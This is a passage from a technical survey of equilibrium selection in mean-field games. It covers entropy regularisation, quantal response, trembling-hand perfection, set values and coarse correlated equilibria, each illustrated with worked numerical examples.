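The right-hand side has slope β/(2τ) at m = 0 and flattens out on both sides. If τ is below β/2, there are three solutions, and if τ is at least β/2, only m = 0 remains. With β = 4, the equilibrium shares are:

| Temperature | Equilibrium shares of option 1 |
|---|---|
| 0 (exact) | 0, 0.5, 1 |
| 1 | 0.02, 0.5, 0.98 |
| 1.8 | 0.24, 0.5, 0.76 |
| 2 or more | 0.5 |

As the temperature rises, the outer equilibria move inwards and merge with the even split at τ = 2, leaving it as the only equilibrium. In the original game, every learning rule based on best responses moves away from the even split, which gives players half the average payoff of the other two equilibria. At high temperatures learners move towards it, because the penalty for departing from a coin toss outweighs the incentive to conform. Regularisation thus produces a unique equilibrium by changing the game,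 and its uniqueness is little guide to which equilibrium players would reach in the original game.

Exploitability doesn't reveal the problem, because the even split is also an exact equilibrium of the original game. Someone who ran the algorithm at a temperature of 2.5 would see it converge quickly to a policy with zero exploitability, and could easily conclude that the herding game has only one equilibrium.

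Prior descent makes several outcomes possible again, and the starting prior now selects among them instead of the starting forecast. At a temperature of 2.5, each regularised game still has exactly one equilibrium, but it depends on the prior. A uniform starting prior keeps the population at the even split forever. With a starting prior that gives option 1 a probability of 0.51, option 1's share in successive games is 0.55, 0.69, 0.89 and 0.97, and it continues towards 1.

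Another approach is to start at a high temperature and lower it gradually, using each equilibrium as the next starting point. With a uniform prior and an advantage of a = 0.5 for option 1, the equilibrium share choosing option 1 rises continuously from about 0.5 at very high temperatures to 0.70 at τ = 2.5, 0.99 at τ = 1, and finally 1. Gradual cooling therefore selects the option with the baseline advantage and never reaches the equilibrium of the original game in which everybody chooses option 0.

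### What a high temperature can't repair

Akbaş and colleagues extend the contraction result to stationary games in which players maximise their long-run average reward. These games have no finite horizon or discount factor to limit how far the effects of a change can spread. The theorem instead assumes that, with probability at least ε, the next state is drawn from a fixed distribution that doesn't depend on the current state, the action or the population.

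Let K and L be Lipschitz constants for the transition probabilities and the rewards, which bound how much they vary with the state, the action and the population. If K < ε and

τ > K L (ε + K) / ( ε² (ε − K) ),

then the map from one population distribution to the next is a contraction. The stationary distribution is then unique, and the iteration converges to it geometrically.

The condition K < ε doesn't involve the temperature. Regularisation only smooths the players' choices, so it has no effect on feedback that runs through the dynamics. Consider a stationary version of the epidemic game with Cui and Koeppl's parameters, where w = 0.81 and ill players recover with probability 0.3. At a very high temperature, players socialise with probability about one half, so infections spread at a rate of about 0.405. This exceeds the recovery rate, so there are two stationary equilibria, one without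 illness and one with about 26% of the population ill. Raising the temperature further doesn't remove either.

Akbaş and colleagues illustrate their theorem with a routing game. Users have a good or a bad connection and choose between a stable route, which reduces their reward by 0.5, and another route, which reduces it by 0.2. A good connection adds 1 to the reward. A larger share of users with bad connections lowers both everyone's reward and the chance of a good connection. The theorem's threshold is about 0.793. At a temperature of 2, the iteration reaches the equilibrium in 20 rounds. Users then choose between the routes almost at random, taking the stable one with probability 0.472 if their connection is good and 0.481 if it is bad.

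The example also shows how large the bias can be. In the exact equilibrium about 29% of users have a bad connection, compared with 24% in the regularised one. A user who always took the cheap route in the regularised equilibrium would raise their average reward from about 0.32 to 0.42. Iteration would converge here without regularisation, because the exact best response is the same against every population. Congestion affects both routes equally, and a direct calculation shows that the cheap route is always the best choice.

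Akbaş and colleagues acknowledge, citing Yardim and colleagues, that guarantees of this kind need heavy regularisation, which biases the computed equilibrium. Their own regularisation threshold falls with K, so the bias can be small when transitions depend only weakly on actions and on the population.

### Is the randomness a mistake by the players?

So far, the entropy term has been a computational device and the difference from the exact equilibrium an error. But people don't always choose the best option, and the logit response may describe them better than exact optimisation does. Economists call such behaviour a quantal response. McKelvey and Palfrey introduced the quantal response equilibrium in 1995. In it, each player correctly foresees how the others will behave and responds in this way. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*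 (2026) calls the players "stochastic optimizers", who choose better actions more often than worse ones. *Tractable Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games through Risk Aversion* (2024) describes the equilibrium as a Nash equilibrium among players whose strategies must be quantal responses.

*Bounded Rationality Equilibrium Learning in Mean Field Games* (2024) applies the concept to mean-field games, with agents who estimate the value of each action with some noise. The logit formula follows exactly if the errors are independent and Gumbel-distributed with scale τ, and each agent picks the action that looks best. The agents have no desire to randomise and are not penalised for failing to, so the entropy term is only a convenient way to calculate their behaviour.

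Under this interpretation, if the temperature of 2.5 describes the players in the congestion game, the correct prediction is p = 0.555, not the exact equilibrium at 0.625. Prior descent then makes no sense as a correction, because it would remove mistakes that people really make. The modeller has to estimate the temperature from behaviour and can't raise it just to make an algorithm converge.

The same applies to uniqueness. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* counts uniqueness among the benefits of bounded rationality, but the herding game has a unique equilibrium only if the temperature is at least β/2. If β = 4 and the players' behaviour implies a temperature of 1, the game has three equilibria, and a model with only one would misdescribe it.

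The logit model also depends on how the modeller lists the options. Suppose the congestion game lists option 1 under two names, and players who pick either name join the same crowd. The exact equilibrium still has 62.5% of players on option 1. But at a temperature of 2.5 with a uniform prior, the regularised share rises from 55.5% to 64.9%, because players who choose partly at random now have two ways to pick option 1. A prior that splits option 1's original weight between the two names brings the share back to 55.5%, so a uniform prior is a substantive assumption about behaviour.

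Other papers model limited rationality differently. *Robust Mean-Field Games with Risk Aversion and Bounded Rationality* (2026) combines quantal responses with aversion to uncertainty about the initial population, and cites evidence from Goeree and colleagues that the combination fits human behaviour better than either feature alone. In *Reinforcement Learning in Stationary Mean-field Games*, Subramanian and Mahajan (2019) instead describe a player's policy by a set of parameters and require only that no small change in them would improve the expected reward to first order. This condition is easier to verify than optimality over all policies, but it doesn't smooth the response to the population, and it can admit policies that a larger change would improve.

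## Can a stricter definition of equilibrium discard the implausible ones?

Entropy regularisation changes the players' objective, and common noise changes the randomness they face. A refinement keeps the game unchanged but adds requirements for an equilibrium beyond the usual one that no player gains by deviating. The best-known refinement is trembling-hand perfection, which the economist Reinhard Selten proposed in 1975 for games with finitely many strategies.

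### Surviving small mistakes

Suppose that a messaging app is worth p to each user, where p is the share of the population that uses it, and that doing without it is worth 0. Everybody using the app is an equilibrium. Nobody using it is also an equilibrium, because an app without users is worth 0 too. But if 0.1% of the population installs the app by accident, it is worth 0.001 to everyone else, and they should all install it.

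Selten's definition rules out equilibria of this kind. A set of strategies is completely mixed if every player chooses every option with positive probability. An equilibrium is trembling-hand perfect if some sequence of completely mixed strategies converges to it and each player's equilibrium strategy is a best response to every member of that sequence. In the app game, completely mixed behaviour always gives the app some users, so not using it is never a best response. Using it is a best response when the share of users is 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on, so only "everybody uses it" is perfect. *Analysis of trembling hand perfect equilibria in quantum games* (2007) gives a similar two-player example. Every finite game has at least one perfect equilibrium, and according to *The complexity of approximating a trembling hand perfect equilibrium* (2014), the definition excludes many equilibria that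 rely on empty threats.

With infinitely many strategies, Selten's definition can be too strict. In the effort game, let c = 1/2 and b = 1, and limit effort to the range from 0 to 2. The only equilibrium is for everybody to choose 2. If a few players make mistakes, the average falls to 2 − δ, and the best response to that is 2 − δ/2. An effort of 2 is therefore never a best response when some players make mistakes, so the definition would reject the game's only equilibrium.

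*A general definition of perfect equilibrium* (2025) lists many definitions for infinite games, some based on completely mixed strategies and others on finite approximations of the game. Campi and colleagues adopt one by Flesch and colleagues, which is equivalent to Selten's in finite games. It requires a sequence of trembling populations and a sequence of exact best responses to them, both converging to the equilibrium. The effort game's equilibrium meets this requirement because 2 − δ/2 approaches 2 as δ shrinks.

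### Trembles that respect the dynamics

Campi and colleagues describe the population's behaviour by a joint probability distribution of controls and paths, as in Lacker's existence proof. An equilibrium P is trembling-hand perfect if there are trembling populations P₁, P₂, … and responses Q₁, Q₂, … such that

- both sequences converge to P;
- each Pⱼ has full support, meaning that it gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of every relaxed control;
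- under each Pⱼ, players' paths follow from their controls through the dynamics, given the flow that Pⱼ itself produces;
- each Qⱼ is an exact best response to the flow of Pⱼ.

Full support applies to whole plans of action, so a single player who trembles may follow the wrong plan without randomising. But across the population, players use every action at almost every moment.

Without the third condition, every equilibrium would pass, because the trembles would not have to change where players go. Take any equilibrium and let a small share ε of players draw their controls at random from a distribution with full support. Then give these players paths drawn independently from the equilibrium distribution, whatever controls they chose. A player whose control is top speed could then be assigned a path that stays in one place. The population flow hasn't changed, so the equilibrium policy is still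 a best response to it, and all the other conditions hold as ε goes to zero.

Campi and colleagues prove that a perfect equilibrium exists under the same growth and coercivity conditions as in Lacker's theorem. When actions and coefficients are bounded, they draw the controls of a share ε of players from a distribution with full support and let the other players respond optimally to the flow that the two groups produce together. A fixed-point theorem gives a solution for each ε. As ε shrinks, some sequence of these solutions converges to a perfect equilibrium.

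### A game in which one of two equilibria is perfect

In Campi and colleagues' example, players start at 0 and choose a velocity between 0 and 1 at every moment. Each player's position is also affected by their own noise. There is no penalty for moving. At time T, a player at x receives xM, where M is the population's average final position.

If M is positive, the only best response is to move at full speed, which makes M equal to T. If M is 0, every control is optimal, but nobody can move left, so M is 0 only if everybody stands still. The game therefore has exactly two equilibria, "full speed" and "standing still".

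Standing still is not a perfect equilibrium. In a population with full support, a positive share of players covers an expected distance of more than T/2. Nobody can move left to offset this, so M is positive and the only best response is full speed. Every Qⱼ is therefore the full-speed equilibrium, and the sequence can't converge to standing still. Full speed is perfect, because if a share ε of players trembles, M is still at least (1 − ε)T.

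The result depends on the range of velocities. Campi and colleagues show that if players can choose any velocity between −1 and 1, mistakes to the left and to the right can cancel, so M stays at 0 and standing still is perfect. Everybody going left is now an equilibrium, as is any behaviour whose average movement is zero, such as half the players going each way, and the refinement excludes none of the equilibria.

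It also depends on movement being free. Suppose velocities are again between 0 and 1, but covering a distance D costs cD. A player's expected reward is (M − c)D, so standing still is the only best response whenever M is below c. For any positive c, a small enough share of trembling players keeps M below c, so standing still is a perfect equilibrium.

### The herding game keeps all three equilibria

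In the herding version of the two-option game with a = 0, everybody choosing option 0 is a perfect equilibrium. If a share ε chooses option 1 by mistake, option 0 is still better by β(1 − 2ε). Everybody choosing option 1 is a perfect equilibrium for the same reason.

The even split is also perfect. It gives both options positive probability, so the sequence of trembling populations can simply stay at p = 1/2. The options are equally good there, so choosing each with probability 1/2 is a best response. Since the even split is not stable under learning, an equilibrium can be perfect without being stable in that sense.

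The two tests differ because the definition requires only that the equilibrium survive one sequence of trembles. If the trembles moved the share to 0.51, everyone would prefer option 1. Requiring an equilibrium to survive every small tremble would leave the congestion game with no perfect equilibrium, because its only equilibrium is also the even split, and at a share of 0.51 everyone would prefer option 0.

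The refinement has no effect in many games whose multiple equilibria don't rely on ties. Suppose that the population doesn't influence how players move, and that an equilibrium policy is the only best response to its own flow. If a small share of players trembles, the flow changes slightly, and under the usual continuity and compactness conditions the best responses to the new flow are close to the equilibrium policy, so the equilibrium is perfect. All three equilibria of Delarue and Foguen Tchuendom's linear-quadratic game are perfect for this reason, including the one at 0 that vanishing common noise rules out. The same argument applies to the two-state alignment game if one extends the definition to finitely many states.

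### Trembles in the motion

Graber applies Selten's idea to the players' movements instead of their choice of strategy. Each player knows the optimal velocity for any expected value of the aggregate, such as the price σ in the game from the discussion of crossing paths. Players intend to move at this velocity, but a small Brownian motion also pushes each of them. The noise makes the final price uncertain, so they respond to its expected value given what has happened so far. Graber calls an equilibrium trembling-hand perfect if the price in the perturbed game converges to the equilibrium price as the noise vanishes.

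The noise adds a diffusion term to the transport equation for σ. As the noise vanishes, the solution converges to the entropy solution, which also describes large finite populations in the alignment game. Graber's theorem requires a smooth price function, but the earlier game with a step function is easier to work out. Its price is 1 if the final average is negative and 0 otherwise. If the average starting position ξ is strictly between 0 and T, staying put and moving left are both equilibria.

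With noise, the expected price varies continuously with the current average, so it must equal 1/2 at some boundary value of that average. Players there move left at speed 1/2, so the boundary must be at s/2 when time s is left to reach 0 at the deadline. The entropy solution therefore selects price 1 if the average starting position ξ is less than T/2 and price 0 if it is greater. With T = 1, a population with ξ = 0.3 moves left, and one with ξ = 0.7 stays.

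The test with two sequences keeps both equilibria in this game. A few mistaken players don't push the final average across 0, so the price and the best response stay the same. Players in Graber's version also respond to the possibility that accumulated noise will change the price, and this selects one equilibrium even when the noise is tiny.

Graber also bounds the error for small noise. Because it isn't clear how to add independent noise to a general distribution, the theorem represents the population by N points in d dimensions. The difference between the perturbed price and the entropy solution, integrated over all starting configurations, is at most a constant times

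εᴺ (Nd)^(7/2) e^(Ld(2N+1)t) (1 + V),

where εᴺ is the size of the noise, t is the horizon, L bounds how quickly the optimal velocity changes with position, and V measures how much the final price varies across configurations. The exponential factor grows with N, so the noise has to shrink just as fast. With ε = 0.1 and 100 points, its size is 10⁻¹⁰⁰. In return, after taking N-th roots, the error is at most proportional to ε in the limit of large N.

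This method selects a price for almost every configuration of points, but not for arbitrary distributions. It can also select a price that no equilibrium produces, such as the limit of 1/2 in the step game with ξ = T/2. Graber conjectures that such cases are negligible when the optimal velocity has a suitable structure. Other kinds of noise can select other equilibria, and Graber regards each selection principle as a modelling choice.

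Graber also suggests a refinement for finite games, discarding equilibria that don't converge to a mean-field equilibrium. Suppose T = 1 and, in the step game, 50 players start at 2 and 50 at −1. The players at 2 move to 1 if they expect price 1, and those at −1 stay if they expect price 0. Each player responds to the average position of the other 99. For a player who ends at 1, those positions add up to −1, so the price is 1. For a player who ends at −1, they add up to 1, so the price is 0. Both groups' expectations are correct, so this is an equilibrium, but the groups face different prices. In a mean-field game everybody faces the same price, so no mean-field equilibrium corresponds to this one.

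### Keeping every equilibrium

Iseri and Zhang (2021), in *Set Values for Mean Field Games*, take the opposite approach. They don't choose among the equilibria, but study the set of all values that the equilibria give to the players. A value here is a function that gives the expected cost from each starting state. In the alignment game with T = 1 and an even start, the set has three members:

| Final mean | Cost from state −1 | Cost from state 1 |
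|---|---|---|
| −0.618 | −0.618 | 0.146 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.618 | 0.146 | −0.618 |

The set of equilibrium values is unique even when there are several equilibria. If there is only one equilibrium, the set contains only the value function that solves the master equation. It can also be much simpler than the set of equilibria. For example, if costs are constant, every policy is an equilibrium, but there is only one value.

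The main gain is dynamic programming, which lets one compute the set backwards in time. To find the values at time t, one fixes a later time r and considers every flow from t to r, with every equilibrium value at r for the distribution that the flow reaches. Each such value serves as the terminal cost of a shorter game that ends at r. Iseri and Zhang prove that the values at t of the shorter games in which the flow is an equilibrium are exactly the set of values at t for the whole game. An equilibrium remains one when play resumes at r, and two equilibria that fit together at r form an equilibrium of the whole game.

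In the alignment game with T = 2 and an even start, the equilibrium with final mean 0.866 has mean 0.53 at time 1. From there, the game over the remaining unit of time has only one equilibrium, which costs 0.06 from state −1 and −0.87 from state 1. With these as terminal costs, the game from time 0 to time 1 has an equilibrium that takes the mean from 0 to 0.53, and its starting costs are −0.23 and −0.87, as in the full game. The value at time 1 has to match the flow that leads there. Players who expected this value would not stay evenly split until time 1.

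Feinstein, Rudloff and Zhang had developed the approach for games with finitely many players in *Dynamic Set Values for Nonzero Sum Games with Multiple Equilibriums* (2020). In such games, dynamic programming holds if strategies can depend on the past, but generally fails if they depend only on the current state. In mean-field games it holds in both cases.

### Approximate equilibria and the choice of policies

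Iseri and Zhang call the set of values of exact equilibria the raw set value, and note that it is very sensitive to small changes in the game. In the app game, a bonus of 0.001 for using the app removes the equilibrium in which nobody uses it. Iseri and Zhang therefore define the set value through approximate equilibria. A function belongs to the set value if, for every ε > 0, it is within ε of the value of some ε-equilibrium.

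With this definition, the set values of N-player games converge to that of the mean-field game. The N-player policies may respond to the distribution of all players, but only at a bounded rate. One player's deviation then changes everyone else's behaviour by order 1/N, which rules out punishments like those in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The limit also retains equilibria that exact N-player equilibria never approach. The set would therefore still include the values of the alignment game's equilibria in which the initial majority loses, because nobody in a large population gains much by deviating from them.

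The set of equilibria also depends on which policies players may use, as an example from Iseri and Zhang shows. Each player starts in state A or B with equal probability, then chooses a probability a, between 0.1 and 0.9, of ending in A. The player's cost is a(1 − a) plus the share of the population that ends in A. No single player can affect that share, so each minimises a(1 − a) by choosing either 0.1 or 0.9.

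If players consider only the date and their current state, 10%, 50% or 90% of them end in A, and the total cost is 0.19, 0.59 or 0.99 respectively. If they can also consider their starting state, the cost can take more values. For example, if 30% start in A, 10% of those players and 90% of the others can end in A, for a cost of 0.75. If players can randomise, every cost from 0.19 to 0.99 is possible. Iseri and Zhang prove that with randomisation, letting policies depend on the past adds no further values.

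### Does consistency over time select anything?

Equilibrium values satisfy dynamic programming, so they are consistent over time. Averboukh and Mayorga (2026), in *Mean field game value multifunction*, prove a converse for players who have their own noise and move in a space that wraps around at its edges. They start with a proposed set of value functions for each time and distribution. If the proposal is closed (it contains the limits of its members), equals the terminal payoff at the final time, and satisfies dynamic programming over short intervals before then, every function in it is the value of an exact equilibrium. One can therefore check a proposal step by step without solving the forward-backward system over the whole horizon. The proposal must be closed because the intervals stop short of the final time, and only closedness links the earlier values to the terminal payoff.

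In their setting, the set of all exact equilibrium values is closed, so they don't need approximate equilibria. They also construct a game that has at least two equilibria from every starting time earlier than T − ε, but only one from starting times close enough to T. The strength of the terminal payoff's response to the population has to grow in proportion to 1/ε.

Requiring consistency over time does not single out one equilibrium, because more than one set of equilibrium values can meet the requirement. In the alignment game, the set of all equilibrium values is consistent. So is the smaller set that comes from equilibria in which a majority never loses members, and it still allows both outer equilibria from an even split when more than half a unit of time remains. Iseri and Zhang leave how to choose a value from the set to future research. A player in the alignment game who knows the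 whole set still has to guess what the others expect before deciding whether to switch.

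## What do correlated and coarse correlated equilibria add?

Players who can't tell which equilibrium the others expect could follow a shared signal. Traffic lights, for example, give each driver an instruction worth obeying as long as the other drivers obey theirs. Game theorists model such a device as a mediator, who randomly draws a plan for the whole population and privately recommends to each player their part of it. In a correlated equilibrium, which Aumann introduced in 1974, nobody gains by disobeying a recommendation they have heard. Moulin and Vial's coarse correlated equilibrium is a weaker condition, because players must decide whether to obey before they hear the recommendation.

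### A lottery over flows

In a mean-field game, the mediator draws a mix of policies from a lottery whose odds everyone knows. Each player receives one policy π from the mix, and when everybody follows their recommendation, the population produces a flow ν. Players see only their own recommendation. The lottery is

- a correlated equilibrium if E[J(u(π); ν)] ≤ E[J(π; ν)] for every rule u that replaces each recommended policy π with some policy u(π);
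- a coarse correlated equilibrium if E[J(π′; ν)] ≤ E[J(π; ν)] for every fixed policy π′.

A player who rejects the recommendation before seeing it can't tailor the alternative policy π′ to it, so every correlated equilibrium is also a coarse correlated equilibrium. If the lottery has only one outcome, both conditions reduce to the definition of a mean-field equilibrium.

Muller, Elie and colleagues (2022) use this formulation in *Learning Correlated Equilibria in Mean-Field Games*. Earlier, in *Correlated equilibria and mean field games*, Campi and Fischer (2020) let the mediator draw a policy and a flow together, and required the flow to result from the distribution of policies given that flow. Muller and colleagues prove the two formulations equivalent. Bonesini, Campi and Fischer (2022) extended the approach in *Correlated equilibria for mean field games with progressive strategies*.

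*Coarse correlated equilibria for continuous time mean field games* (2023) extends coarse correlated equilibria to continuous time. The population's distribution at each date must equal the conditional distribution of a player's state, given the whole random flow of distributions. A weak mean-field equilibrium also has a random flow, but its players observe the flow as it unfolds, whereas here a player learns about it only through the recommendation.

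The lotteries are also approximate equilibria in finite games with many players. If rewards are Lipschitz in the population and transitions don't depend on it, a player in an N-player game can gain at most order 1/√N by deviating from a mean-field lottery. When transitions do depend on the population, Muller and colleagues prove only a bound of order N^(−1/4) for general lotteries.

### Congestion leaves the mediator nothing to do

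In the two-option game under congestion with a = 0, the average payoff at share p is −β[p² + (1 − p)²]. A player who refuses and always picks option 1 expects −βE[p], and one who always picks option 0 expects −β(1 − E[p]). The coarse condition is therefore

E[p² + (1 − p)²] ≤ min( E[p], 1 − E[p] ).

The left-hand side equals 1/2 + 2E[(p − 1/2)²], so it is at least 1/2, while the right-hand side is at most 1/2. Both must equal 1/2, so p is always 1/2. The only coarse correlated equilibrium is therefore the ordinary one.

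The same is true of every game that satisfies the strict Lasry–Lions condition and has transitions that don't depend on the population. Let ν* be the equilibrium flow, and let R(ν* | ν) again be the reward of an agent who behaves like ν* in a population that follows ν. Monotonicity and the optimality of ν* give

R(ν* | ν) − R(ν | ν) > R(ν* | ν*) − R(ν | ν*) ≥ 0

for every ν other than ν*. A player who refuses and plays the equilibrium policy therefore gains whenever the mediator draws any other flow, so the mediator can only ever draw ν*.

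If the monotonicity sum can be zero, other lotteries can be coarse correlated equilibria. In rock-paper-scissors against a random opponent, suppose the mediator picks one of the three options at random and tells everybody to play it. Followers always tie and get 0, and a player who commits to an option in advance also gets 0 on average, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium. It isn't a correlated equilibrium, because a player who hears "rock" would do better playing paper. Averaged over the lottery, each option has probability 1/3, as in the ordinary equilibrium. Muller and colleagues prove that such averages are equilibria in all monotone games whose rewards are affine in the population, if some policy reproduces the average.

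### Herding admits many lotteries

In the herding version with a = 0, the inequality turns round and becomes

2E[(p − 1/2)²] ≥ |E[p] − 1/2|.

If p isn't random, this condition holds only at the three equilibria, 0, 1/2 and 1. If p is random, it holds whenever the mean of p is 1/2, and also when a public coin, however biased, sends everybody to option 0 or everybody to option 1.

For example, let the share p be 0.4 or 0.6 with equal probability. Neither share is an equilibrium, but a player who is told to choose option 1 infers that p is 0.6 with probability 0.6. The expected payoff is then 0.52β from option 1 and 0.48β from option 0, so the player obeys. The lottery works only because players are uncertain about p. If the mediator announced p to everyone, only lotteries over the three ordinary equilibria would still work.

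In the two-option game, correlated and coarse correlated equilibria are the same. A player who always picks option 1 deviates only when the recommendation is option 0, so committing to option 1 in advance is as good as switching to it after hearing "0".

Average payoffs in these lotteries can take any value from β/2 to β, whereas ordinary equilibria give only the two extremes. The wider concept therefore gives a weaker prediction, and the worst case is no better. It has no effect in the mean-field prisoner's dilemma, because a policy that is strictly best against every flow is the only one that can be recommended.

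### Improving on a unique equilibrium

A mediator can help in some games that have only one ordinary equilibrium. In the two-state alignment game with an even start and T = 0.4, that equilibrium is the even split, where everyone's cost is 0. Suppose instead that the mediator tosses a fair coin to choose a state and tells players in the other state to switch at rates that bring the final mean to M in the chosen direction. A player who refuses doesn't know the direction, so their expected final cost is 0 in either state, and switching only costs effort. Followers have an average cost of

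(1 − √(1 − M))²/T − M²,

where the first term is the least effort that moves the population that far. At M = 0.475 this is −0.036, the best that a benevolent planner could achieve. Such lotteries exist as soon as T exceeds 1/4, whereas ordinary equilibria with a majority need T above 1/2. At T = 1, the best lottery gives −0.348, compared with −0.236 in the ordinary majority equilibria.

This works only if a player who refuses cannot watch the crowd, whose behavior would soon reveal how the coin landed. The definition ensures this by letting a deviating policy depend only on the player's own starting point and random shocks.

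Campi, Cannerozzi and Cartellier (2023), in *Coarse correlated equilibria in linear quadratic mean field games*, study a stylised game in which countries cut their emissions. A country's state X is its cumulative abatement, which it changes at rate α, subject to its own noise. With M the population's average abatement, its payoff per unit of time is

aM − bM²/2 − α²/2 − (ε/2)(M − X)².

The first two terms are the benefit of everyone's abatement, the third is the country's own cost, and the last is a loss of reputation for differing from the others. No single country affects M, so the only ordinary equilibrium is free-riding, in which average abatement stays at its starting level.

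The mediator instead draws a random rate Z, with mean z and variance s². Each country is to abate at rate Z, plus a correction towards the average that offsets its own noise. Campi and colleagues plot an example with T = 5, a = 2, b = 1, ε = 1, a starting average of 0.1, z = 0.6 and s² = 0.06. Their formulas give the following payoffs:

| | Free-riding equilibrium | Plotted lottery | Best lottery of this kind | Planner |
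|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected final abatement | 0.1 | 3.1 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| Payoff gain over free-riding | 0 | 4.45 | 5.88 | 7.22 |

The best lottery has z ≈ 0.50 and a standard deviation of only 0.08, and it closes about four fifths of the gap to the planner's outcome. The plotted lottery closes about three fifths, partly because it makes countries abate more than is worthwhile for them.

Refusing is unattractive because a country that doesn't know Z can't keep pace with the others. In the plotted example, a refuser loses s²T³/6 = 1.25 in reputation by not knowing Z. It gains back s²T/2 = 0.15 by not following the random part of Z and another 0.18 by abating less than average, for a net loss of 0.92.

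Campi and colleagues prove that, in their linear-quadratic games, a coarse correlated equilibrium with a deterministic flow is always the ordinary equilibrium, so a different outcome requires a random flow. It also needs the reputational term, since free-riding is the only coarse correlated equilibrium when ε = 0. Lotteries of this kind with a random Z need εT² to exceed 3. Campi and colleagues also prove that no coarse correlated equilibrium in these games matches the planner's payoff unless the planner's solution is already an equilibrium. In the alignment game, the mediator can match the planner's payoff because the planner has two equally good solutions to randomise between.

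Uniqueness of the ordinary equilibrium doesn't determine whether a mediator can help. The alignment and abatement games both reward conformity, so neither satisfies the Lasry–Lions condition. The abatement game still has a unique equilibrium because its reputational cost, (M − X)², is displacement monotone.

### Learning without regret

Coarse correlated equilibria also arise from simple learning rules. A player's external regret is the difference between what the best fixed policy would have earned over all past rounds and what the player earned. A rule is no-regret if the average regret per round goes to zero.

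Online mirror descent has this property, and the reason is easiest to see in a one-shot game in continuous time. Let yₐ(t) be the total reward that option a would have paid up to time t, and let players choose options with probabilities proportional to exp(yₐ). The function log Σ exp(yₐ) then grows at exactly the rate at which the average player earns. It starts at log |A|, where |A| is the number of options, and it never falls below the largest yₐ. After time t,

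(reward of the best fixed option) − (reward earned) ≤ log |A|,

so the average regret is at most log |A|/t. Nothing in this argument restricts how rewards depend on the population, so it needs neither monotonicity nor a potential. With discrete rounds, a fixed step size adds an error proportional to the step.

With several dates, the calculation applies separately in each state, weighted by how often the comparison policy visits that state. If transitions don't depend on the population, these weights are the same in every round, so the bound carries over. Muller and colleagues also state their theorem for population-dependent transitions, but the weights can then change between rounds, and this argument no longer works.

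A mediator could pick one past round at random and tell everyone to behave as the population did in that round. Muller and colleagues call this lottery the empirical play, and show that it is an ε-coarse correlated equilibrium exactly when the average regret is at most ε. As the regret vanishes, the empirical play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria, but it need not approach any particular member of the set, and the latest policy need not converge at all.

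In rock-paper-scissors, for example, continuous-time online mirror descent circles the equilibrium forever, but the lottery over points on the cycle approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. Players who follow this lottery do no worse than someone who always plays the same option, although a player who noticed the cycle could beat them by anticipating it.

Under congestion, by contrast, the set has only one member, so the regret bound constrains the policies themselves. In the two-option game with a = 0, the bound implies that the time average of (p − 1/2)² is at most log 2/(2βt). With β = 4 and t = 100, p is typically within 0.03 of 1/2. In the herding game, empirical play converges to the ordinary equilibrium on the side that starts with a majority, so learning doesn't generate the public coin.

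To reach correlated equilibria, a learning rule has to control swap regret, which compares what players earned with what they would have earned had they replaced each policy with another every time they used it. Muller and colleagues use an algorithm called mean-field PSRO, from *Learning Equilibria in Mean-Field Games* (2021), because neither online mirror descent nor their variant of fictitious play is known to reach these equilibria.

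This is consistent with the finding that equilibria can be hard to compute. That finding concerns a single policy that is optimal against the population flow it generates, whereas the empirical play is a lottery over policies that may each be far from optimal.

Approximate coarse correlated equilibria can exist even where approximate equilibria don't. In the subsidy game from the section on existence, option 1's advantage jumps from 1 to −1 when its share exceeds 1/2. If the mediator draws a share of 1/2 − δ or 1/2 + δ with equal probability, a player who refuses to follow the mediator gains only δ. The game still has no exact coarse correlated equilibrium, and Muller and colleagues prove the same for a very similar game.

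### Bad advice and broken promises

A coarse correlated equilibrium can recommend an option that is never worth choosing. Muller and colleagues give an example with three options. The payoff from A is the combined share of players on A and C, the payoff from C is 0.05 less than that, and the payoff from B is the share on B. Suppose the mediator tells everybody to choose C with probability 0.95 and B with probability 0.05. Followers expect 0.9525, while someone who always chooses A expects 0.95, because they get 0 when everyone else chooses B. Players therefore don't gain by refusing before they hear the recommendation. A player who hears "C" would do better to choose A, so a correlated equilibrium can't recommend C.

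Online mirror descent doesn't produce this lottery either. The total reward of A grows faster than that of C by 0.05 per unit of time, so the probability of C shrinks exponentially relative to that of A. The set of coarse correlated equilibria therefore includes outcomes that this learning rule never reaches.

Players must also keep their commitments. Once a country in the abatement game has heard Z, it knows the path of the average and would gain by abating less. In the plotted example, this gain is about 0.21 on average, which is small next to the 4.45 that the scheme brings each country, but the scheme would break down if every country abated less. It needs a treaty or some other commitment that binds countries before Z is drawn. Campi and colleagues describe their model as a toy example and don't claim it is the right way to analyse climate agreements.

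A mediator also has to run the lottery. Muller and colleagues argue that having multiple equilibria matters less here than for ordinary equilibria because the mediator coordinates the players. This is true once everybody knows and trusts a particular lottery, but the mediator still has to choose which one to offer.

Campi, Cannerozzi and Tzouanas (2026), in *Optimal Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Mean Field Games*, treat that choice as an optimisation problem in which the mediator looks for the coarse correlated equilibrium that minimises its own cost, such as total emissions. A lottery over two coarse correlated equilibria is also a coarse correlated equilibrium, so the set of them is convex, which the set of ordinary equilibria usually isn't. In their linear-programming formulation the set is also compact and the mediator's cost is linear, so an optimal coarse correlated equilibrium exists.

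Their algorithm minimises the mediator's cost plus λ times the external regret. It raises λ when the regret is positive and lowers it, though never below zero, when the regret is negative. After K rounds, the averaged lotteries are within order 1/√K of solving this problem. The proof doesn't need monotonicity. It does assume that the population doesn't affect how players move, that some lottery makes refusing strictly worse than obeying, and that a refuser always has exactly one best policy. The second assumption fails in the two-option game under congestion, where the only available lottery makes refusing exactly as good as obeying.
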